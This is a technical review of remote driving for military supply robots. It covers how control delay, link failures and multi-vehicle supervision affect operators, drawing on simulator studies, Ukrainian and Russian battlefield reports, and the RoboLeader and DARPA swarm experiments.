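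Drivers may not realise that delay is causing their difficulties. *Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) reports three simulator experiments in Sweden in which 114 people drove through town and countryside with round-trip delays between 74 and 289 ms. Of the 88 drivers who were not told how long the delay was, only three mentioned a change in it, and two of those competed in online racing. Others blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or their own tiredness. In two of the experiments, drivers felt less in control at the longest delay, but their measured driving was hardly worse. Repeating the same route may have hidden some of the effect, because drivers learned where to expect hazards, such as a child running out from behind a bus.

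In a fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track from a laboratory 36 kilometres away, with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most of them noticed a change at 495 ms, and preliminary results showed that they found the driving more demanding. Some attributed the difficulty to wind at the track. An operator who blames the wind has no reason to report a failing link or slow down for it, so the screen should show the current delay.

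### Why the limits disagree

*How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, cites research in which workload rose sharply once total delay passed 150 ms. Yet a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and others, summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, found driving no worse at 150 ms than with no added delay. At 300 ms, driving was clearly worse on a difficult course between pylons, but often still tolerable in simple or slow tasks.

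One explanation is that effort rises before driving gets worse. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of ten people who steered a simulated robot by joystick. Signals associated with mental workload first changed at delays between 100 and 200 ms, while speed and accuracy first fell between 200 and 300 ms. A limit of 150 ms may therefore suit an operator who has to drive for hours, even if a fresh volunteer can manage 300 ms for a few minutes.

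Speed explains another part of the gap. Several reviews give 170 ms as the delay at which performance suffers. *Evaluation of a Predictor Based Framework in High-Speed Teleoperated Military UGVs* (Zheng, Brudnak and colleagues) traces this figure to a simulator experiment at 55 miles per hour (89 km/h). A vehicle at that speed travels 4.2 metres in 170 ms, as far as a truck at 30 km/h travels in half a second.

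The studies also count different delays:

| Study | What the stated delay counts | Task | First reliable decline in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Delay added to the commands | Steering a robot along a route | 300 ms |
| Lim and colleagues | Delay added to the commands | Lane changes between cones | 500 ms |
| Jernberg and Andersson (simulators) | Full round trip | Town and country roads | Little change up to 289 ms |
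| Trautmannsheimer and colleagues | Delay added to a 413 ms round trip | Roadworks and other hazards | More steering reversals at 300 ms (about 700 ms in all) |

An army buying a system with "300 ms latency" needs to ask the supplier which delays that figure includes. If it excludes a camera and a steering motor as slow as those in the Luxembourg car, the full round trip is close to 700 ms.

The delay on real links also varies, so drivers can't get used to it. But Zheng and colleagues found no reliable difference between constant and varying delay when 19 people drove a simulated Humvee, a light military truck. Ji and colleagues' simulations suggest that the variation might matter at higher speeds when most video packets are lost. With an average delay of 460 ms and about 90 percent of packets lost, two random patterns of delay led to nearly the same path at up to 11 km/h, but to very different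 paths at up to 22 km/h. With fewer lost packets, a varying delay had much the same effect as a constant one with the same average.

*Every Move You Make* (Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the delay stays within known bounds, engineers can treat it as fixed at its longest value. This makes the vehicle's response predictable, but the operator then always drives with the longest delay.

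### What the screen leaves out

A remote driver would be worse off than one in the cab even without delay. *Predictive Display with Perspective Projection of Surroundings in Vehicle Teleoperation* (2022) lists some of the reasons: the driver can't feel the vehicle accelerate, usually has a screen smaller than a windscreen, and sees the road from an unfamiliar angle.

Hardin and colleagues surveyed 16 people who drive remotely for a living, mostly passenger vehicles, and interviewed four. Interviewees said that distance and speed were hard to judge and that small objects on a flat screen strained their eyes. Drivers of heavy goods vehicles wanted an alert when the vehicle began to roll, because the camera barely shows it. In the survey, 69 percent found the work more stressful than sitting in the vehicle as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful.

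These drivers needed practice, in some cases six to eight weeks and in one case up to six months. Laboratory volunteers typically get a few minutes, so experiments may underestimate how well trained soldiers could drive at moderate delays. Training helps less with fatigue. One interviewee thought that nobody should drive remotely for more than three two-hour sessions a day. Under that limit, staffing one remote-driving seat around the clock takes four drivers, not counting cover for leave or illness.

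Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and others in which heavy video compression lengthened people's reaction times. With milder compression, people thought they were doing worse, but their reactions were no slower. Mild compression might matter more on a dirt track, because it tends to blur the fine texture that distinguishes a rut from a shadow.

### Predicting the vehicle's position

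A predictive display is meant to hide the delay from the driver. The computer at the driver's station stores the commands whose effects are not yet visible in the video. It runs them through a model of the vehicle to estimate where the vehicle will be when the next command reaches it. Then it draws that position on the delayed picture, or shifts the whole picture to match.

The US Army has worked for years on compensating for delay in remote driving. Brudnak reported in *Predictive Displays for High Latency Teleoperation* that a predictive display gave a significant improvement over uncorrected delay in a simulation. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, 19 drivers went faster, kept closer to the track and steered less with a prediction system than without one. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) cites an experiment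 with 57 people in which a simple predictive display improved performance by 20 percent. NREC claims that its own system improves speed, controllability and error rates by 60 percent.

Prediction is harder with a real camera than in a simulator, where Zheng and colleagues could redraw the virtual world from any position. Because a real camera has not yet recorded what lies behind the next obstacle, shifting its picture leaves gaps that software has to fill.

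Cardinaels and colleagues tested whether it helps remote drivers to see a robot's predicted path or the time at which each command will take effect. Their 24 volunteers steered a simulated robot with a round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum between the Earth and the Moon. A line showing the predicted path shortened the task and reduced how often drivers moved a little and then waited to see what happened. Showing the timing of commands made no measurable difference.

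A test with a real vehicle was less encouraging, because a predictive display did not reliably improve on plain remote driving. Prakash, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Reference-Pose Tracking for Delay-Robust Vehicle Teleoperation*, had four people drive a small electric car at 10 km/h over a public 5G network, which delayed commands by 33 ms and video by 173 ms on average. With only four drivers, the test could have missed a modest benefit, and the short delay and low speed left less for the display to correct.

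### Slowing down or giving up the steering wheel

The simplest remedy is to drive slowly. Cutting the speed from 30 to 10 km/h reduces the distance the vehicle travels during a half-second delay from 4.2 to 1.4 metres. Software can enforce this. In *Methods for UGV teleoperation with high latency communications*, Witus, Hunt and Janicki (2011) limited an operator's commands according to the delay. But at 10 km/h a ten-kilometre supply run takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, so a drone has three times as long to find the truck.

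Another remedy is to send the vehicle a destination instead of steering commands. In *TORIS* (2013), a system for ground robots, the operator's joystick sets a heading and a distance, and the robot does the fine steering itself. Prakash and colleagues tested a more continuous version, in which the driver's steering produces a new target position and heading about 30 times a second. At 10 km/h, the target is 2.8 metres ahead of the car's position in the video. By the time the message arrives, the car has moved 0.6 metres closer, and the onboard computer works out how to cover the rest. The network delay no longer affects the fine steering, because the car does it onboard.

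This method cut the average distance from the intended path by up to 66 percent compared with plain remote driving. In the slalom, remote drivers using the other methods overshot partly because they called for faster steering than the car's motor could deliver. The onboard computer avoided this by slowing the car first. All four drivers refused to try 13 km/h without this method. They always used it last, after six laps with the other two, so practice may have improved the result. But the predictive display, which always came second, brought no reliable gain, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

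In shared control, the remote operator steers, but software on the vehicle can override the steering. In a simulation for *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021), a car with such software passed between closely spaced obstacles without a collision, even with a 500 ms round-trip delay and no predictive display. The software needs the positions of the obstacles, which are easier to obtain in a simulation than in tall grass.

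Predictive displays, shared control and Prakash and colleagues' method still require one person's full attention. Neglect time increases only if the operator can mark a corridor and let the vehicle find its own path through it.

### Mud, slopes and fear

Most of these volunteers drove on firm virtual roads with good grip. On mud, a truck may slide or stop while its predicted position keeps moving, and the driver finds out only after the full delay. Prakash and colleagues warn that predictions get worse on slippery surfaces because the vehicle model does not account for them. Cardinaels and colleagues included wheel slip, slopes and vibration in their simulation, and tested a display of how far the robot might stray from its predicted path. The display made the task feel easier but did not reliably improve performance. Their robot was a small indoor model, and the disturbances were identical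 in every condition.

Slopes and rough ground also affect the video. A remote driver can't feel the truck lean and has to judge it from the tilt of the horizon. Kelly, Chan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental Validation of Operator Aids for High Speed Vehicle Teleoperation*, tested ten drivers on a difficult course and found stabilised video and predictive displays among the most valuable aids. But if stabilisation levels the horizon, it removes the visible sign that the vehicle is about to tip over, so the screen needs a separate tilt gauge.

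In a 2006 experiment with ground robots, Luck and others found that longer delays slowed tasks but did not significantly worsen the driving. It made no difference whether the delay affected the commands or the video. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' summary, delay mattered most in hard tasks such as moving through confined spaces. A heavy truck on a narrow forest track also has little room to spare, and it cannot stop as quickly as a small robot.

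Fear is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Some of Jernberg and Andersson's drivers remained uneasy for a while after a simulated near miss, although nobody had been in danger. A soldier driving remotely from a dugout may be under fire, short of sleep and responsible for a wounded passenger. Lim and colleagues' volunteers could give up on the cones at a delay of 900 ms because nothing was at stake. It is unclear whether a frightened operator would also speed up or would stop the truck in the open, and either reaction could lead to the loss of the vehicle.

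## What happens when the control link breaks

A remote driver can cope with a half-second delay by slowing down, but if the link breaks, the driver loses control and the vehicle follows whatever rule its designers gave it. How often the link breaks depends on its type, the terrain and enemy action.

### Six kinds of link

Direct radio works best when nothing stands between the two antennas. In a mesh network, each radio passes on the others' messages, so a signal can travel around a hill, while a relay drone carries a radio above hills and trees. Control signals can also travel through ordinary mobile phone masts. Satellite internet, in Ukraine mainly SpaceX's Starlink, lets an operator sit in another city. A fibre-optic cable connects the operator to the vehicle and unrolls behind it as it drives.

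The direct-radio range in the table comes from *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) and applies to many early Ukrainian robots. Supply routes in Ukraine now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the kill zone. The mesh and relay ranges come from a Ukrainian company commander near Kharkiv, whom David Kirichenko interviewed for CEPA, a US policy institute. The delays cover only the network's part of the round trip.

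| Link | Range | Network delay, round trip | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | 2–5 km | Short | Hills, buildings, trees, jamming |
| Mesh radio | About 7 km | Short, but each relay adds to it | Losing one relay can break the chain |
| Relay aircraft | About 30 km | Short by radio; usually under 50 ms if the aircraft carries a satellite terminal | Wind, short battery life, enemy fire |
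| Mobile network | Wherever masts still work | 30–40 ms | Limited capacity for outgoing video, power cuts |
| Low-orbit satellite | Almost unlimited | 20–40 ms under open sky | Trees, bridges, jamming, the provider's decisions |
| Fibre-optic cable | Length of the cable | Under 1 ms | Cable snags or breaks, though no jammer can block it |

Weather can ground a relay aircraft when a unit needs it. During a NATO exercise in Latvia in May 2026, wind grounded the drones one day while a small ground robot kept scouting, according to Military Times' *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026). Relay equipment also drains the aircraft's battery. In *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026), a drone carrying a Starlink terminal had about 9 percent less charge after 27 minutes than the same drone without one. Its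 connection slowed about every 13 seconds, with delays of up to 140 ms, probably because it was switching satellites or beams.

### Measurements on real networks

A remotely driven vehicle mostly sends data, but phone companies design their networks for customers who mostly receive it. For *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues recorded sensor data from a research car and streamed it over public 5G in Minneapolis. The best network could carry an average of 78 megabits per second from the car. One camera needs 8 megabits per second, but four cameras and a lidar (laser scanner) need 309.

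A single camera worked in most situations, but the researchers worried that an emergency could happen during one of the worst delays. When the connection switched back and forth between masts as the car turned, the delay of each video frame rose by up to 85 percent. Late frames also held up the frames behind them.

In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) measured an average video delay of 202 ms on a public 5G network in Luxembourg, with peaks above 300 ms. They judged their car safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h. In later Luxembourg tests by Provost and colleagues, 5G was only slightly faster than 4G, with a median video delay of 190 ms compared with 202 ms. The two networks shared the same core equipment. A private 5G network in Hungary did better, with a round trip of about 30 ms between two towns, or 120 ms with software and actuators included,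 according to *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An army could get similar results by bringing its own masts, but the enemy could then attack them.

Satellite delay is also short enough for slow driving, but interruptions are a greater problem. In *The Starlink Robot*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) mounted a terminal on a small wheeled robot. On tree-lined paths, the round-trip delay often jumped to between 40 and 100 ms, and they warn of brief interruptions when few satellites are in view. Driving at a jogging pace instead of a slow walk made little difference.

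In Finland, a car with a Starlink terminal lost its connection under a bridge and on curved slip roads lined with dense trees, according to *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025). In a city test for *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025), one turn cut the connection to OneWeb, a rival satellite network, for more than 20 seconds. Starlink dropped out for about a second at a time during the same turn, though it was disrupted more than OneWeb in other places. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) explains that an outage can continue after the vehicle passes the obstacle, because the terminal sometimes has to search the sky before it reconnects.

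Armies publish less about their own radios. In spring 2021, US Army engineers in New Jersey tested radios meant for robotic combat vehicles. They mounted the radios on several moving vehicles, drove through urban, open and wooded terrain, and simulated electronic attacks. *Army engineers field-test robotic combat vehicle communications* (Douglas, 2021) reports that directional antennas strengthened the signal towards friendly forces and helped to block jammers. But the article gives no figures for range, delay or lost connections, so planners can't use it to work out how far behind its robots a control vehicle could stay. A directional antenna also has to keep pointing the right way while the vehicle turns and bounces.

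### From a missed signal to a stationary truck

In a typical design, the control station sends the vehicle a short signal several times a second. Each signal restarts an onboard timer. If the timer runs out before the next signal arrives, the vehicle's computer treats the link as lost and starts its link-loss behaviour.

The length of the timer is a compromise. At 30 km/h, a truck with a half-second timer travels about 4 metres with nobody steering before it reacts, but it also brakes to a halt at every one-second satellite dropout. A three-second timer avoids those stops, but the truck travels 25 metres before reacting, which is enough to leave the road on a bend.

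Slowing down before stopping eases the problem. Suppose the truck starts to slow gently half a second after the link drops and brakes hard only after three seconds. A one-second dropout then slows it by about 2 km/h. In a longer outage it stops after about 28 metres, compared with 37 metres if it had kept its speed for the full three seconds.

The timer can also miss a video failure, because steering commands need so little capacity that they may still get through after the video has frozen. The truck would then keep following commands from a driver who can't see, so the vehicle should also check that new video is reaching the control station. Bidochko notes that losing the video link alone can leave a robot stranded in a crater or on an exposed road.

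Each response to a lost link has its own risks:

| Response | On a road | In a convoy | Under drone observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Traffic behind may hit it | Trucks bunch up behind it | It spends longer in view |
| Stop and wait | It blocks the road | Every truck behind it has to stop | It becomes an easy target |
| Switch to another link | The driver may have no picture during the switch | Trucks on different links may lose contact with each other | The new transmission may give away its position |
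| Retrace its path | It meets traffic coming the other way | It runs into the truck behind | Drones may be watching the route it came by |
| Continue to a set point | It may hit an obstacle that its software misses | It may close up on a truck that has stopped | It keeps moving, but nobody can divert it from an ambush |

Retracing the path makes sense when terrain has blocked the signal, because the vehicle had a connection a few metres back. It doesn't help if a jammer has just switched on or the relay drone has crashed. The vehicle also needs a record of its route. Without satellite navigation, it has to work this out from its cameras or the turning of its wheels, and the wheels are unreliable for this on mud because they slip.

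Continuing to a set point requires software that can drive. Bidochko lists continuing or returning after a loss of communications among developers' current priorities, which suggests that many robots in Ukraine can do neither. If a robot can do both, its response has to be chosen for each stretch of the route. Stopping may be reasonable on a quiet lane under trees, but continuing may be better on an open road with drones overhead.

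Switching to another link has the fewest drawbacks, provided that link still works. The robot that CEPA describes had 16 connection points and could switch between them automatically. The Latvian Natrix robot carries two radios as backups for Starlink, according to Developments Today's *Autonomy still depends on connectivity*. But dense woodland weakens both radio and satellite signals, so the backup radios may offer much less protection there.

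### When both backups fail

Developers of self-driving vehicles often use a remote driver as a backup. Fezeu and colleagues describe one who takes over when a vehicle is about to meet conditions that its software can't handle. Developers of remotely driven robots instead add software that can drive when the link fails. Even if a vehicle has both, neither backup works when it has no link and meets conditions that its software can't handle.

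*93% of route without operator*, an October 2026 report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, describes a Ukrainian supply mission in which a robot drove itself along 93 percent of a 20-kilometre route in combat conditions. Another robot had already scanned the route with lidar to build a three-dimensional model. The unit's commander said that such robots depend less on a continuous link. This one still needed a link for the 1.4 kilometres that an operator drove, which gives an idea of how much of a route might be at risk if the link breaks.

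Suppose the link on such a route is also down for 7 percent of the distance. If the gaps in the link are unrelated to the places where the software needs help, the robot will need help and have no link for only about 100 metres on average. If the same patches of forest cause both problems, that distance rises to the full 1.4 kilometres.

Several things could cause the control link and the vehicle's autonomous driving system to fail at once. Branches that block a satellite signal can also hide the edge of a track from the cameras. Jamming satellite navigation can make the software's estimate of the vehicle's position unreliable, and the commander CEPA interviewed said that Starlink terminals need the same signals to find their satellites. A nearby explosion can break both the antenna and the cameras.

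A unit could reduce this risk by measuring signal strength during the scanning run. It could then put a relay near the places where the software is most likely to need help, or choose another route.

None of the wartime reports discussed here describes a clear case of a robot's software and control link failing together, and few of the robots had much software. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, that at most 1 percent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

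If both fail, the vehicle can usually still stop, but somebody has to fetch it. The company near Kharkiv does this with "Mr. Hook", a ground robot with a hook welded on. One night, after several attempts, its driver hooked a broken-down robot and towed it back. Mr. Hook also needs a working link, so it could get stuck in the same dead spot unless it used a different link.

### Broken links in war

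The most detailed count of link failures comes from the Uran-9, a Russian armed robot the size of a small tank. At a conference in April 2018, a researcher from a Russian Defence Ministry institute described its trials in Syria. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*, operators could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away among low buildings. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) gives the intended range as up to three kilometres. At the shorter distance, operators would be within range of many of the weapons the robot was meant to keep them away from.

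The operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. At most, the short losses totaled 17 minutes and the long ones three hours. A timer that ignores brief gaps would not have helped with the long ones. Bendett qualifies the account with "if true".

These figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because neither account gives the number of missions or the hours driven. Nineteen failures would mean about one an hour over 20 hours of driving, but only one every four or five days of continuous driving over 2,000 hours.

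The Ukrainian reports have the same gap. Ukraine's ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by August 2026, but detailed accounts of broken links cover only a handful. The recorded cause of a loss can also be misleading. If a robot loses its link, stops and is then hit by a drone, its unit may record only the drone strike. To calculate a useful rate, researchers would need the hours driven on each type of link and terrain, and the length of every dropout.

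Individual cases better show what a bad link does to a mission. The commander near Kharkiv told CEPA that he had once helped another unit guide a robot carrying a wounded soldier across 1.7 kilometres of the kill zone. The unit relied entirely on Starlink, which he recalled dropping out every five metres, and the trip took two and a half hours. At a steady 5 km/h it would have taken about 20 minutes, so the poor link kept the wounded soldier in the open about seven times as long. From his experience, the commander guessed that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

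An operator who loses radio contact cannot tell from the silence alone what has happened. In March 2026, Ukrainian paratroopers near Pokrovsk used a Bizon ground robot to evacuate a soldier who had lost a foot to a mine. Levytska (2026), in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*, reports that the crew had to hide the robot from drones overhead. Nets along the road made it hard to turn into the forest, so they stopped on the road, where a Russian drone hit the robot. For 10 to 15 minutes the commander heard nothing and thought the soldier was probably dead. He wanted to send a drone to look.

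About five minutes later the soldier telephoned. He had jumped out and reached a neighbouring unit, whose soldiers continued the evacuation. According to ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026), it was the intercom with the soldier in the robot's capsule that broke, and the drone hit the robot while it was moving. Neither account says whether the crew could still steer. The case is therefore weak evidence about control links, but it shows how dangerous stopping on an open road can be, whatever the reason.

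Losing a long-distance link can also bring operators back within range of the enemy. In March 2026, a Ukrainian commander said that soldiers were now accompanying many Russian ground robots. Russian forces had lost access to Starlink and had to steer the robots with handheld consoles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*. This is one side's claim about its enemy, and the commander's unit had seen only some of Russia's robots, but the difference in control range with and without Starlink makes it plausible. Ark Robotics' small Ark-1 robot has a control range of 500 metres where satellite navigation is unavailable, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Ark Robotics UGV used in NATO's Crystal Arrow exercise*. A company representative said that with Starlink, someone in Kyiv could drive it in Latvia.

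Forests disrupted communications during a NATO exercise in Latvia, even without enemy jamming. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine UGV 'Simba' rolls out of the shadows in NATO Baltic exercise* (2026) reports that the maker of Simba, a Ukrainian supply robot, acknowledged that Starlink was hard to rely on in the dense woods there. Latvian troops in the same exercise could still use the Ark-1 to scout up to 15 kilometres away. The battalion also considered using an aerial drone to extend communications over the last stretch of a mission.

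Russia has also been jamming satellite internet since mid-2026. Analysts told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that a new jamming system had worked on parts of the front. They doubted Russian claims that it could disable the whole network, because each system is expensive, covers a small area and reveals its position by transmitting. A ground robot might therefore lose its link on one stretch of a route and regain it further on, if its software can drive it that far without an operator.

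A failure at the provider can affect the whole front at once. In July 2025, a software fault shut down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the service was down along the entire front. A drone commander said combat operations had been postponed, according to Mediafax's *Pana globală Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ale Ucrainei*.

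The provider can also change the service without warning. In October 2026, SpaceX capped the speed at which its military terminals would work. Interfax-Ukraine's *Starlink restrictions complicate work of interceptors* reports that terminals lost their connection at speeds between about 72 and 161 km/h, depending on the equipment. Service returned after ten days, but Ukraine reported a similar limit in November, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*. Most ground robots are far too slow to reach the limit, but they could still lose their link if it ran through a faster relay aircraft.

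## Experiments on supervising several vehicles at once

Even with a perfect link, an operator in charge of several vehicles can look closely at only one at a time. Researchers have therefore tested how much people miss as the number of vehicles grows. They usually measure workload (how much of a person's capacity the job takes up) and situation awareness (how well the person knows what is happening and what is likely to happen next).

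### Measuring workload and awareness

The standard measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and also their effort, frustration and performance. They then compare these six scales in pairs, 15 pairs in all, and pick the one in each pair that mattered more. The number of times they pick a scale becomes its weight:

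workload = sum of (rating × weight) / 15

A single workload score for a half-hour task hides short peaks. An operator who has 28 calm minutes and two frantic ones may report a moderate workload, although a truck is most likely to have an accident in those two minutes. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that people fill in the questionnaire after the task, so it can't warn of overload in time.

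Researchers measure how much attention an operator has left by adding a second task, such as watching for gunmen near the operator's own vehicle, and counting the mistakes. The result depends on which task the operator puts first. An operator who lets the robots wait can do very well at spotting gunmen, so researchers need the scores for both tasks.

To measure awareness, researchers pause the simulation, blank the screen and ask operators questions such as which areas the robots have searched. This partly tests memory, so an operator who knew where to look on the screen could still fail. The pause also gives operators a rest they wouldn't get in the field.

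Heart rate and breathing can be recorded continuously, but both rise with fear as well as work. Eye trackers record where people look, how often they blink and how wide their pupils are. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, found that people's pupils were widest, on average, in the condition they rated as hardest. But neither pupil width nor blink rate reliably distinguished individuals who reported high workload from those who reported low workload. Pupils also react to light, so readings taken in a vehicle driving in and out of shade would be hard to interpret.

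### Four robots or eight

The US Army Research Laboratory tested RoboLeader, a software agent that sits between the operator and a team of robots. When a road is blocked or new intelligence arrives, RoboLeader identifies the affected robots and proposes new routes, which the operator accepts or changes.

For the first experiment, reported in *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) recruited 30 people from the Orlando area and trained them for about an hour. Each person searched a simulated town twice, once with four ground robots and once with eight. The robots followed planned routes on their own while the person looked for targets in the robots' video, clicking on small pictures to enlarge them. Six events in each run required a new route. Half of the people had RoboLeader's help. The table shows averages across the two groups.

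| Measure | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Roadside bombs found, out of 10 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Score on five awareness questions | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | 64 | 69 |

With eight robots instead of four, people found about 12 of the 20 targets instead of 15, and their awareness score almost halved. Their reported workload rose by only five points, so a buyer who looked only at the workload questionnaire might conclude that the extra robots had almost no effect on the operator.

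RoboLeader shortened the average mission from 23.8 to 20.7 minutes, but it did not reliably improve the search or people's awareness. People using it enlarged the robots' videos less often, which Chen and colleagues interpret as complacency. The evidence for this is weak, because shorter missions leave less time to enlarge videos, and people who enlarged them less often did not reliably find fewer targets.

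The experiment had no trials with one or two robots, so it can't show where the decline begins. A 2009 review by Wang and others, which Chen and colleagues cite, concluded that the benefit of adding ground robots levels off between four and "9+" robots, depending on their autonomy and the surroundings. That review covered searches for targets. Cargo trucks don't need someone to watch their video constantly, so one person might manage more of them, unless the operator also has to watch for ambushes.

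### Watching a convoy and the street outside

Wright and colleagues' experiment was closer to convoy work. Thirty civilians each played the commander of a crewed vehicle that travelled through a simulated town with a ground robot and a drone. They had to keep the three vehicles the right distance apart and change the route when necessary. They also had to spot armed people and vehicles in camera views that covered all sides of their own vehicle. Everyone did this with three levels of help:

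| Help from RoboLeader | Threats spotted | False alarms per run | Awareness questions correct | NASA-TLX workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 2.4 | 71% | 69 |
| Keeps the spacing | 65% | 3.2 | 76% | 55 |
| Keeps the spacing and proposes routes | 64% | 2.4 | 77% | 47 |

Without help, people looked at the camera views less often and for shorter periods, and they missed almost half of the threats. They did better when they had help with spacing. Help with routes made the job feel easier still, but people spotted no more threats. Even with the most help, they missed more than a third. Everyone in the experiment managed a convoy while watching the cameras, so it is unclear how many threats they would have missed if they had only watched the cameras.

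Individual results varied widely around these averages. Without RoboLeader's help, people with good spatial orientation answered 84 percent of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 57 percent for the rest. RoboLeader nearly closed this gap. But people with good orientation were best at spotting threats when it handled only the spacing, and did worse when it also proposed routes. People who often played action video games also tended to have better awareness. An army that selected its operators could therefore do better than these averages, but the most automated version might not suit the people it selected.

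### The cost of switching

When people switch tasks, they respond more slowly and make more mistakes for a while. Earlier research reviewed by Wright and colleagues found that preparing for the switch reduces this effect but does not remove it, and that the effect is larger when the two tasks are of different kinds. Going from looking for gunmen to adjusting the gap between two trucks is a switch between different kinds of task.

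More automation can make each switch between vehicles harder, because an operator who has not been following a vehicle must first find out what has happened to it. In the hypothetical example of trucks on a good road, another ten seconds of reorientation per call would cut the basic fan-out from 21 trucks to 16.

Workload and accuracy may depend on recent changes in the number of vehicles as well as on the number itself. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people online seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to report its colour and rate their workload. They tended to rate a clip as more demanding when the swarm had just shrunk by two drones than when its size had stayed the same, and as less demanding when it had just grown by two or four. After changes of eight or more, the differences in workload ratings faded, but accuracy instead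 fell when the swarm grew and improved when it shrank.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that the earlier workload still affects people after a small decrease, and that small increases give people time to adjust. But people who based each rating on their previous one would produce much the same pattern. The viewers also gave no commands, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this kind of monitoring. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about an operator who takes over another unit's trucks halfway through a mission.

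### When the agent is wrong

*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* describes an experiment with four ground robots and a route-planning agent called RoboLeader. The researchers made RoboLeader prone either to propose unnecessary route changes or to fail to propose one when the road ahead was blocked, and they set its reliability at either 60 or 90 percent.

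A needless proposal takes time, but it appears on the screen and the operator can reject it. A missed hazard produces no proposal, so the operator has to notice the hazard unprompted, possibly while looking at another vehicle. In an earlier study of target alerts, summarised by Chen and colleagues, people with poor control of their attention did better than others when the alerts gave many false alarms, but worse when the alerts missed many targets. This would make sense if these people relied more heavily on the alerts.

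In the convoy experiment in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias*, the RoboLeader agent proposed the right route 66 percent of the time, and operators had to reject its bad routes while watching for threats and talking to headquarters. An operator who accepted every proposal would have sent the convoy the wrong way about one time in three. Checking every proposal avoids these errors, but if checking a route takes as long as planning one, the agent saves no time. At 99 percent reliability the agent would save a lot of time, but operators would see so few bad routes that they might stop checking.

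One possible remedy is for the agent to display its reasons. However, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, report a case in which people's effort and complacent behaviour both increased. Reading an explanation takes effort and can keep the operator from looking at the road.

### One commander and a hundred small robots

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, worked with much larger numbers of vehicles in its OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. At the programme's final field exercise, in November 2021, two teams sent swarms of small drones and wheeled robots through a mock town at Fort Campbell, Kentucky. One team's system, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), was meant to let a single operator command more than 150 vehicles.

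The other team measured its commanders' workload. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. The commander stood in a building near the launch area, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Icons showed each vehicle's battery level, link and current task. The commander could pick a building and order the swarm to survey it, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own paths, and fresh drones could replace those with low batteries. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

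Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were above the overload threshold of 60 out of 100. The average estimate was 47, while the commanders' own ratings averaged only 33.

These figures are quite uncertain. The commander could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers took visual workload from a model of one person supervising one large drone. The noise meter kept failing. Stress raised the commander's heart rate, which made them seem physically busier than they were. The study had only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years. Adams and colleagues also did not count the events the commanders missed, so the study can't be compared directly with the laboratory experiments.

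Malfunctions seem to have strained the commanders more than the number of vehicles did. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while a commander was trying to direct just 30 virtual vehicles and the control system kept failing. Less than half an hour later, with the system working, the same commander had more than 100 virtual vehicles moving and a mostly normal workload. At another point, position reports arrived at least half a minute late, and the other commander recalled "flying blind".

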